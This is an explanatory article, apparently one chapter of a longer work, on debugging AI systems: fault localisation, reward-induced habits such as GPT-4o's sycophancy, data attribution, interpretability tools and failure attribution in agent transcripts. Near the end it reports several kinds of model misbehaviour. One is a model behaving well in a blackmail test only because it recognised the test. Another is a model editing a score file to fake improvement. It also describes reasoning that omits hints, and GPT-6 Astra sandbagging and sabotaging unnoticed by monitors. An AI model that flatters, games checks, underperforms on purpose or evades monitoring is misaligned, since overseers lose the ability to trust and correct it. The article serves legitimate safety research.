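The program that trains a network is also code, but mistakes in it rarely cause a crash. A programmer might choose a bad learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), batch size (how many examples each step uses) or activation function (the formula a unit applies before passing on its value). The program still runs to the end but produces a poor network. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview by a group that builds such tools, notes that one symptom can have many causes. If the training score stops improving, the learning rate may be wrong, the data may have the wrong scale, or a layer may have stopped passing on its signal.

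In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested four specialised tools and the language model GPT-4 on 22 faulty training programs. Thirteen contained one deliberate mistake each, and the other nine came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. Recall is the share of true faults that a tool named, and precision is the share of its reported faults that were correct.

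| Tool | How it looks for faults | Recall | Precision | Recall with other working repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Compares training runs with those of known faulty programs | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | Checks the program against 23 rules without running it | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Checks rules in the program and during training | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Watches for known symptoms during training | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
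| GPT-4 | Reads the program | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 found every deliberate mistake and 62% of the faults in the Stack Overflow programs. It did so partly by making many suggestions, an average of 6.5 per query, which a programmer would have to test to find the right one. On one Stack Overflow program whose only fault was its learning rate, it identified that fault in one of ten attempts. GPT-4's training data may also have included these public posts and their answers. But GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

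The last column of the table shows a more basic problem, which is that one faulty program can have many repairs. Kim and colleagues changed the settings of each faulty program one at a time, retrained the network ten times after each change, and kept the changes that worked. They found an average of 69 alternative repairs for each deliberate mistake and 28 for each Stack Overflow program. Zeller defines a cause as something whose removal makes the failure disappear, but here dozens of different changes do that. If a tool identifies the batch size as the cause and the programmer identified the learning rate, both can therefore be equally correct.

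These were small networks for tasks such as reading digits or sorting news stories. The researchers describe most collections of real faults as simplistic. *Deep4ge* (2026) also notes that developers usually evaluate such tools on a limited number of programs, and it offers 14,227 labelled training runs as a larger test set. Developers also could not practically retrain a large language model ten times for every suspected setting.

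### Behaviour that a reward produced

A chatbot can also learn bad behaviour from a training program that works as intended. After learning from text and example answers, most chatbots go through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributed this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.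 Users tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear, and engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

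The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, since OpenAI restored only the older model. But the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it could not establish which of them was responsible, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". With ordinary software, a programmer would test the changes separately. But OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, and testing every combination of just four changes would take 16 training runs.

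A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit further back. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mostly in odd metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time engineers checked which answers contained the word. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". On average, Nerdy answers therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other answers.

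The engineers then compared answers to the same training tasks, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This explained why the words appeared in Nerdy answers, but not why they appeared in others. The engineers tracked the model through training and found that creature words became more common at nearly the same relative rate whether or not the prompt asked for a nerdy style. Later training probably also reinforced the habit, because OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers as training examples, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained goblins.

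OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause, so they added an instruction against goblins to its prompt in Codex, the company's programming assistant. The evidence is much stronger than in the flattery case, because the engineers identified one reward signal and showed that it gave higher scores to answers containing the unwanted words. To complete the proof, OpenAI would need to show that a model trained without that signal loses the habit, but it did not report such an experiment.

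### From an answer to the training examples

Searching the training data for goblins was easy because the habit involved distinctive words. For problems without such words, such as a false date or a flattering tone, researchers have developed data attribution to estimate which training examples caused a given output.

The classic method, the influence function, asks how the model's answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write it as follows:

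```
score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)
```

- *q* is the query, meaning a prompt together with the answer under investigation, and L(q) is its loss, which is low when the model considers that answer probable. ∇L(q) is the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. The ᵀ turns this list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single number.
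- *d* is a training document, and ∇L(d) is the same kind of list for the document.
- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's push on the weights into an estimate of how far they would actually move.

A positive score means that giving the document more importance would lower the query's loss, making the answer more probable. To investigate a false date, an engineer enters it as the answer and looks for the documents with the highest scores.

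A model with one weight, its estimate of the price of a coffee, can illustrate the calculation. It trains on five receipts, four for €2 and one mistyped as €7. The loss is half the squared error, so training sets the weight to the average, €3. For a query whose correct answer is €2, the gradient is 3 − 2 = 1. Each correct receipt also has a gradient of 1, while the wrong one has 3 − 7 = −4. H is 1, so the correct receipts score 1 each and the wrong one scores −4. The query here contains the correct answer, so the receipt with the most negative score is the one that caused the error.

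Dividing a receipt's score by the number of receipts predicts how much the loss will change if someone removes that receipt. For the incorrect receipt, the predicted change is −4/5, a drop of 0.8, but the loss actually drops by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. The formula picks out the incorrect receipt but overstates its effect, because it assumes a tiny change and removing a fifth of the data is a large one.

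H has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 4 billion weights has an H with 1.6 × 10^19 entries, far too many to compute. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models by approximating H with a method called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of H with a combination of two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million.

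To test such methods, Yu and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion weights invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from their documents, so they knew which documents each method should identify. When a single document stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked that document first in 70% of cases. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, EK-FAC's top 50 included only 45% of them. Another method, TRAK, dropped from about 90% to below 10%, and to almost nothing when the researchers added irrelevant documents that resembled the question.

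Yu and colleagues traced much of this to the loss. The usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, *p* may be 0.99, so the token that states the fact keeps only a hundredth of its weight and the other words in the document outweigh it. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across several methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

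Plain text search did well throughout the same test. BM25, a search formula from 1994 that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, had an advantage because each invented function had a unique name. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, also matches text, looking for word-for-word overlaps between a model's answer and its training data. Such tools are a sensible first step in tracing a false date, since they can quickly show whether the error appears in the training texts. They cannot prove that the model learned it there, and they are little help with behaviour that has no characteristic words.

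### Removing the examples and training again

Researchers can test an attribution by removing the suspected example, retraining the model and seeing whether the output changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard, but doing it for every example is infeasible, so researchers check a sample. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses two common checks on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One tests how well the attribution method predicts the losses of 100 models, each trained on a different half of the data. In the other, researchers remove the 50 to 300 highest-ranked pieces of text, retrain the model and compare the damage with that from removing random pieces.

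Attributions often do poorly in such tests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models only weakly predicted what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted the data. One reason is that most methods score examples one by one. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores how the examples interact. If two documents contain the same false date, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would fix the error. Better scores do help. On an existing collection of real facts, the new loss of Yu and colleagues improved the retraining results of every method they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

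*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives the most complete example so far, and it concerns a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. The paper studwas on OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. The model usually refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The version from before the last stage of training almost never did this. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better, and an automatic grader had sometimes rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

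To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity as it processed compliant answers and refusals, then ranked the training pairs by comparing this with its activity on each pair. They repeated the last stage of training after either removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, or swapping their "better" and "worse" labels. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%, and swapping the labels cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. They measured these rates on 100 answers to each of 120 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method that uses gradients and $500 for having a language model judge each pair.

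Retraining confirmed that the selected pairs helped cause the fault, whereas OpenAI's two cases had no such confirmation. The retraining did not show that every selected pair contributed. Some harmful answers remained, probably because the ranking missed some of the responsible data or because the fault also had another source.

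## Tracing a chatbot's error to computations inside the model

Engineers who find the training examples behind an error still do not know what the model computed when it gave the wrong answer. Interpretability researchers study this by recording the model's internal activity and changing it while the model runs. They need the model's weights, so outsiders can study models with public weights this way but not most commercial chatbots.

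### Copying activity from a good run

Zeller showed where the sorting program went wrong by setting the list's size to 2 by hand and letting the program continue. Activation patching is the same experiment on a neural network. An engineer runs two similar prompts, one that leads to the right answer and one that leads to the wrong one, and stores the activity from both. The engineer then runs the second prompt again, replacing the activity at one layer and one token with the values from the first prompt's run. If the answer changes, the difference between the two original runs passes through that layer and token.

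A common measure is the share of the gap that a patch closes:

```
restored share = (patched − bad) ÷ (good − bad)
```

Suppose a model gives the right date for a treaty a probability of 90% with one wording of the question and 10% with another. A patch that raises the 10% to 74% restores 64 of the 80 percentage points, or 80% of the gap. Repeating this at every layer and token maps where the information that decides the answer travels. A model with 50 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens has 1,000 places to patch, and a computer can test them all automatically.

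The map shows where to look but not what the activity there represents. It can also mislead when a model computes something twice, because if two paths carry the right date, breaking one of them may not change the answer.

### Separating activity into features

Because of superposition, the units at any one place take part in many features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate them. It converts the activity at one layer into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' patterns. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

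```
loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features
```

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use all its features at once, and the list would be as hard to read as the original units. The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers give up for a shorter list.

In the two-unit layer with patterns for pedestrians, cyclists and snow, a simple autoencoder can use those three patterns as its features. Given the unit values (−0.5, 0.87), it activates the cyclist feature at strength 1 and rebuilds the activity exactly. When a pedestrian and a cyclist appear together, the unit values are (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder activates those two features at strength 0.5 each. The rebuilt activity is then (0.25, 0.43), half of the original. The autoencoder has identified the right features, but the missing half of the activity, which nobody can interpret, still influences later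 layers.

To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them. They test the feature's effect by steering, which means adding its pattern to the model's activity during a run, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes.

### The features behind misaligned answers

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used these tools at OpenAI to look for the features that cause a model's bad answers. The first model they studied had received extra training on inaccurate health information. This narrow training had also made it behave badly on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

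Their autoencoders typically have 2 million features, too many to switch off one at a time. They therefore estimated each feature's effect on a given answer with a formula:

```
δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)
```

Here *d* is the feature's pattern, *a* is the activity on this prompt and *ā* is the average activity over many prompts. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the answer's loss changes with the activity. Suppose a feature is 2 above its average and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of the feature. Then δ is 0.4, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.4. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, this would make the answer about a third less likely.

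The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. They subtracted the δ values within each pair, which largely cancels features that both answers share, and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference. They then steered with each feature, subtracting it in the misaligned model and adding it in a separate, well-behaved one, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. Many of the features changed the rate of misaligned answers by more than random features typically did. An earlier OpenAI method, which picks the features whose activity differs most between two models, found fewer effective features, and their average effect was smaller.

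The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, a fault similar to the flattery in GPT-4o. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 148 pairs of answers, and the same feature ranked first as in the first study. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. The feature, which they call "provocative," is most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme answers.

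Adding the feature shows that it can produce the fault, but not that it did. Subtracting features from the faulty model is a more relevant test for debugging, and many of the 100 passed it. But no single feature is probably the whole cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at features that had become weaker after training on bad advice. Several were related to being a helpful assistant, and steering linked them to good behaviour. An engineer who searched only for features that training had strengthened would have missed them.

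### Following an invented answer

Explaining how features produced an answer takes more than a list of them, so an attribution graph also shows how they connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using readable features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features.

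For a single prompt, a program then draws a graph with a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt and each likely output. It also adds error nodes, which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. A connection's strength is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between the two features, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. For example, if a feature receives +5 from one source and −6 from another, its total is −1 and it stays off. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program removes the less influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the graph then explains 20% less of the model's behaviour.

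In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an invented answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher in their own group, the model replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. The two prompts differ only in the name, so they provide the failing case and the working case that Zeller's method requires.

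The paper is a plausible guess for someone in Karpathy's field, but the researchers wanted to know why the model guessed at all. They had already studied two simpler questions, which asked what sport Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan play. For Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of him. The graph showed that a group of "can't answer" features receives input from features active in any question to the assistant, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default.

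During the Jordan question, features for "known answer" and "known entity" became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

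Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and these suppressed the default refusal. The model had features for a familiar name but none for a matching paper, and once it started to answer, it produced a likely title. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer instead of inventing a title. This meets Zeller's standard of proof, which is that removing the suspected cause removes the failure.

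Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

In this case, an engineer could reproduce the error, locate it and mostly explain it, but would still not have a repair. Permanently weakening the "known answer" features would probably make the model hesitate over questions it can answer, as happened with Jordan. The explanation also does not show why training connected those features so readily to Karpathy's name, so an engineer would not know which training examples to change.

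The success also depended on a good comparison. The decisive fact was that the "can't answer" features were inactive, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that their graphs show only active features by default. The researchers found the inactive ones by comparing known names with unknown ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

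### Reading words that the model has not produced

Anthropic published a different tool in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which parts of a model's activity it could put into words, and whether the model uses those parts to reason. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at a middle layer into a ranked list of words:

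```
word scores = W · J · h
```

The activity is *h*. The table *J* describes how a small change in *h* affects the final layer, at the current token or later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. *W* is the model's last step, which converts final activity into a score for every token. Averaging picks out what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say, whatever the current prompt. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that can be rebuilt from a few of these word patterns.

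When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", without changing the rest of the activity, and the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

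The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, so the researchers checked whether the rest of the activity determined the answers. They built a pattern for each hidden step without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, exchanging the outside part succeeded in only 6%, so most of the effect in these questions came through the J-space.

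This does not hold for every task. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A fault in such routine processing might not appear in the lens's output. The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Swapping number words often failed, possibly because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, so a false date may be harder to trace than a wrong animal.

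The most useful result for debugging comes from a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so an engineer who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it passed. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the patterns for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The perfect score had therefore depended partly on signs that the test was staged.

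Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on transcripts from the safety checks before the release of Opus 4.6. In one transcript, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. The edit was visible in the transcript without the lens, and the lens reading suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. The researchers describe six safety scenarios and report removing patterns to test their effect in only one.

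### How much the methods leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their readable features stand in for the original computation in Haiku and in a small 18-layer research model.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Reconstruction error | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Next tokens that match the original model's | 18-layer model | 50% |
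| Input to important nodes that comes from features, in a representative graph | 18-layer model | 80% |
| Influence on the output that runs through features all the way, in the same graph | 18-layer model | 61% |

The 50% figure comes from a sample made deliberately difficult by leaving out tokens that the original model had predicted with high confidence. The graph for a particular prompt includes error nodes that make its output always match the original model's. These nodes have no inputs and no interpretable meaning, so tracing a path back from a wrong answer ends when it reaches one.

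These gaps are largest for unusual inputs, which cause many failures. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The features come from training on ordinary text and describe unusual text poorly.

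The graphs also don't explain why attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, moves particular information. When the researchers asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model correctly chose B. The graph showed a feature marking B as the right option but not how the model had picked out 1945. If the model had chosen wrongly, the graph would have left out the step needed to explain the error.

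### Agreement, labour and simpler methods

When two methods reach the same result, it is less likely to be an artifact of the tool. Some findings have this support. In a sum with two hidden steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed that the same depths mattered for the answer. Attribution graphs in 2025 and the lens in 2026 both showed that Claude models choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues also note that Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names.

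Ameisen and colleagues ranked how strongly features influenced one another in their graphs, then compared this with a ranking of the effects of switching features off in the real model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Researchers can therefore use the graphs to choose which experiment to run next, but not to replace the experiment. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the tools, although Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. In 2025, Anthropic made the software available for popular models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

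Lindsey and colleagues report that they can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, before any experiments to confirm it. If three in four attempts fail and take just as long, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours of expert time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar figure, a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. An AI agent may work through many thousands of words before it fails. The Jacobian lens is much quicker to read, since it needs only a few multiplications after *J* has been computed for each layer, but someone must still decide which of the listed words matter.

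Complicated tools should also work better than simple ones. The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is to ask for the change in the prompt. Researchers can detect a property such as harmful intent with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity fitted to labelled examples. A commentary from Stanford cites the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 test of how well methods detect and steer concepts in language models. The Jacobian lens also has a simpler alternative, the older logit lens, which leaves out *J* and applies the model's last step directly to the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in the earlier layers.

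Lindsey and colleagues accept that a simpler tool such as a linear probe may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis, but they argue that finding the hypothesis is often the hardest part. Koopman's example makes this a reasonable defence, since an engineer could easily have built a probe for orange safety shirts, but only after suspecting the shirts. A tool that helps researchers find good hypotheses can therefore be worth using even if simpler tools are always better at detecting a property that somebody has already named.

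### The dispute over interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, by velocityeleven, quotes his warning that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

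Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a network with so many interacting parts may have no explanation short enough for a person to understand, and that years of work had produced few practical results. They preferred to study and control large patterns of activity without first breaking them down into small mechanisms.

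Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had reached a narrower conclusion that March. Linear probes had recognised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority. Later in 2025, it set out a more modest programme of choosing a concrete problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether a more elaborate one helps. The disagreement is about aims as much as evidence, since a team can give up on explaining a whole network and still study its activity to solve particular problems.

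By late 2026, Amodei's side can cite results from much larger models than those used in the early research. The blackmail experiment found a weakness in a commercial model that was not apparent from its answers, and the "provocative" feature linked two faults that nobody had expected to share a cause. The finding that a small, readable part of the activity carries much of the reasoning in some tasks weakens the claim that the computations contain nothing short enough to understand. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, a first step towards checking the result outside Anthropic.

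Critics can point out that the Jacobian lens doesn't read most of the model's activity and that 30% of the exchanges failed even in the best models. They can also point to the faults that companies had to fix. OpenAI traced the goblins by counting words and comparing reward scores, and Anthropic found the bugs around Claude by ordinary debugging. Xiao and Aranguri used internal activity only to rank training examples, not to explain the model's mechanism, so their success fits Nanda's programme better than Amodei's.

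To debug an error, an engineer usually does not need to understand the whole network. It is enough to find a suspected cause and check it by intervening, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the answer about Karpathy. Amodei's goal is harder because it also requires confidence that nothing was missed when a search finds no problem. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

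## Finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong

The software around an AI agent keeps a transcript of its messages, its tool calls and the results they return. The transcript usually also contains the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. An engineer can read all of this without knowing anything about the model's weights, so agents look easier to debug than the models inside them. But a transcript may run to hundreds of steps, and the step where something visibly fails often isn't the one that contains the fault.

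### A misread date

Suppose a British company asks an agent to plan a team's trip to a workshop in Leeds. The invitation gives the date as 03/04/2026, which in Britain means 3 April.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the team's email | Finds the invitation |
| 2 | Reads the date and writes "4 March" in its notes | Wrong date |
| 3–6 | Compares trains for 4 March | Picks a suitable train |
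| 7 | Checks who is free on 4 March | The calendar also lists "Leeds workshop" on 3 April, but the agent does not react |
| 8–11 | Chooses a hotel and drafts the itinerary | A tidy plan for the wrong day |
| 12 | Asks the venue to confirm its room for 4 March | Error: no reservation on this date |

The request at step 12 is correct given the agent's notes, so an engineer who examines only that step will find nothing to repair. The fault is at step 2, and the wrong date then passed through ten steps, much as the wrong count in Zeller's program passed through the sorting routine before it reached the output. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, whereas a traditional program throws an exception where it fails. In this case the venue's system happened to return an error, without which the team might have travelled to Leeds a month early.

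An engineer could confirm the fault by changing the note to "3 April" and letting the agent continue from step 3. But correcting step 7 would also have saved the trip, because the calendar showed the right date. Two people reading this transcript could reasonably blame different steps and so propose different repairs, such as a rule for reading dates or an instruction to compare sources.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

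Researchers call this search "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several agents with different roles take turns on a task. For example, one might browse the web while another reads files.

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting that one action, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts, so the decisive error in the Leeds example is at step 2. This is close to Zeller's definition of a cause, but the annotators applied it by reading the logs and checking the websites the agents had used. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their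 labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then had language models do the same job in three ways. A model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, the best score for naming the exact step was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

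`git bisect` uses a pass-or-fail test to choose which half to search, but a transcript has no such test, so the model has to judge which half looks wrong. The chance of at least one wrong choice grows with each halving. A 64-step log takes six halvings, so a model that chose correctly 80% of the time would find the right step in about 26% of cases (0.8^6).

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times and a method can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that accuracy at naming the agent and accuracy at finding the step do not necessarily rise together. The agent's name alone may be of little use to an engineer making a repair, since it does not show, for example, whether a web-browsing agent opened the wrong page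 or misread the right one.

Two other projects from 2025 classified errors as well. MAST, a taxonomy by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of results. TRAIL, a benchmark from Patronus AI, tests whether a model can find every error in a transcript and name its type. Its 148 transcripts contain 841 errors, and the best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

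All these scores come from models that have since been replaced, and current models probably do better. But *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) still says that language models may be unreliable judges of long transcripts. An alternative is to train a specialised model, but this usually requires failures with the faulty step already labelled, and such labels are costly. One such model, AgenTracer, learned from about 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). OAT, a method described in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, doesn't need these labels. It learns from successful runs and looks for the point where a failed run departs from them.

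Another tool, AgentRx, narrows the search before a judge looks for the error. A language model writes conditions that a correct run should meet, and the tool checks every step against them and gives the judge a record of the results. In the Leeds example, a condition that all dates must match the invitation could have flagged step 2. These conditions amount to a partial specification for a single task, but the model that writes them can also misread the invitation.

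The test data has improved more clearly. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators start with a successful run, insert an error at a known step, and keep the result only if the run now fails. The label therefore comes from an intervention rather than a reader's judgement. Inserted errors may still differ from the ones agents make unprompted, and some failures have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). *DeFA* also counts answers that are one or three steps off. This is sensible for debugging, because an engineer who starts three steps from the fault will usually find it quickly.

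### What the written reasoning leaves out

An engineer who finds the step with the mistake will usually read the model's reasoning there to learn why it happened. This reasoning is part of the computation, because the model reads its own earlier text, which is how "4 March" reached the later steps. The reasoning also often explains why the model did something, but that explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

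In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, an engineer who trusted the reasoning would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

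Both models date from early 2025, but newer models' reasoning is not necessarily more revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reasoning that was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

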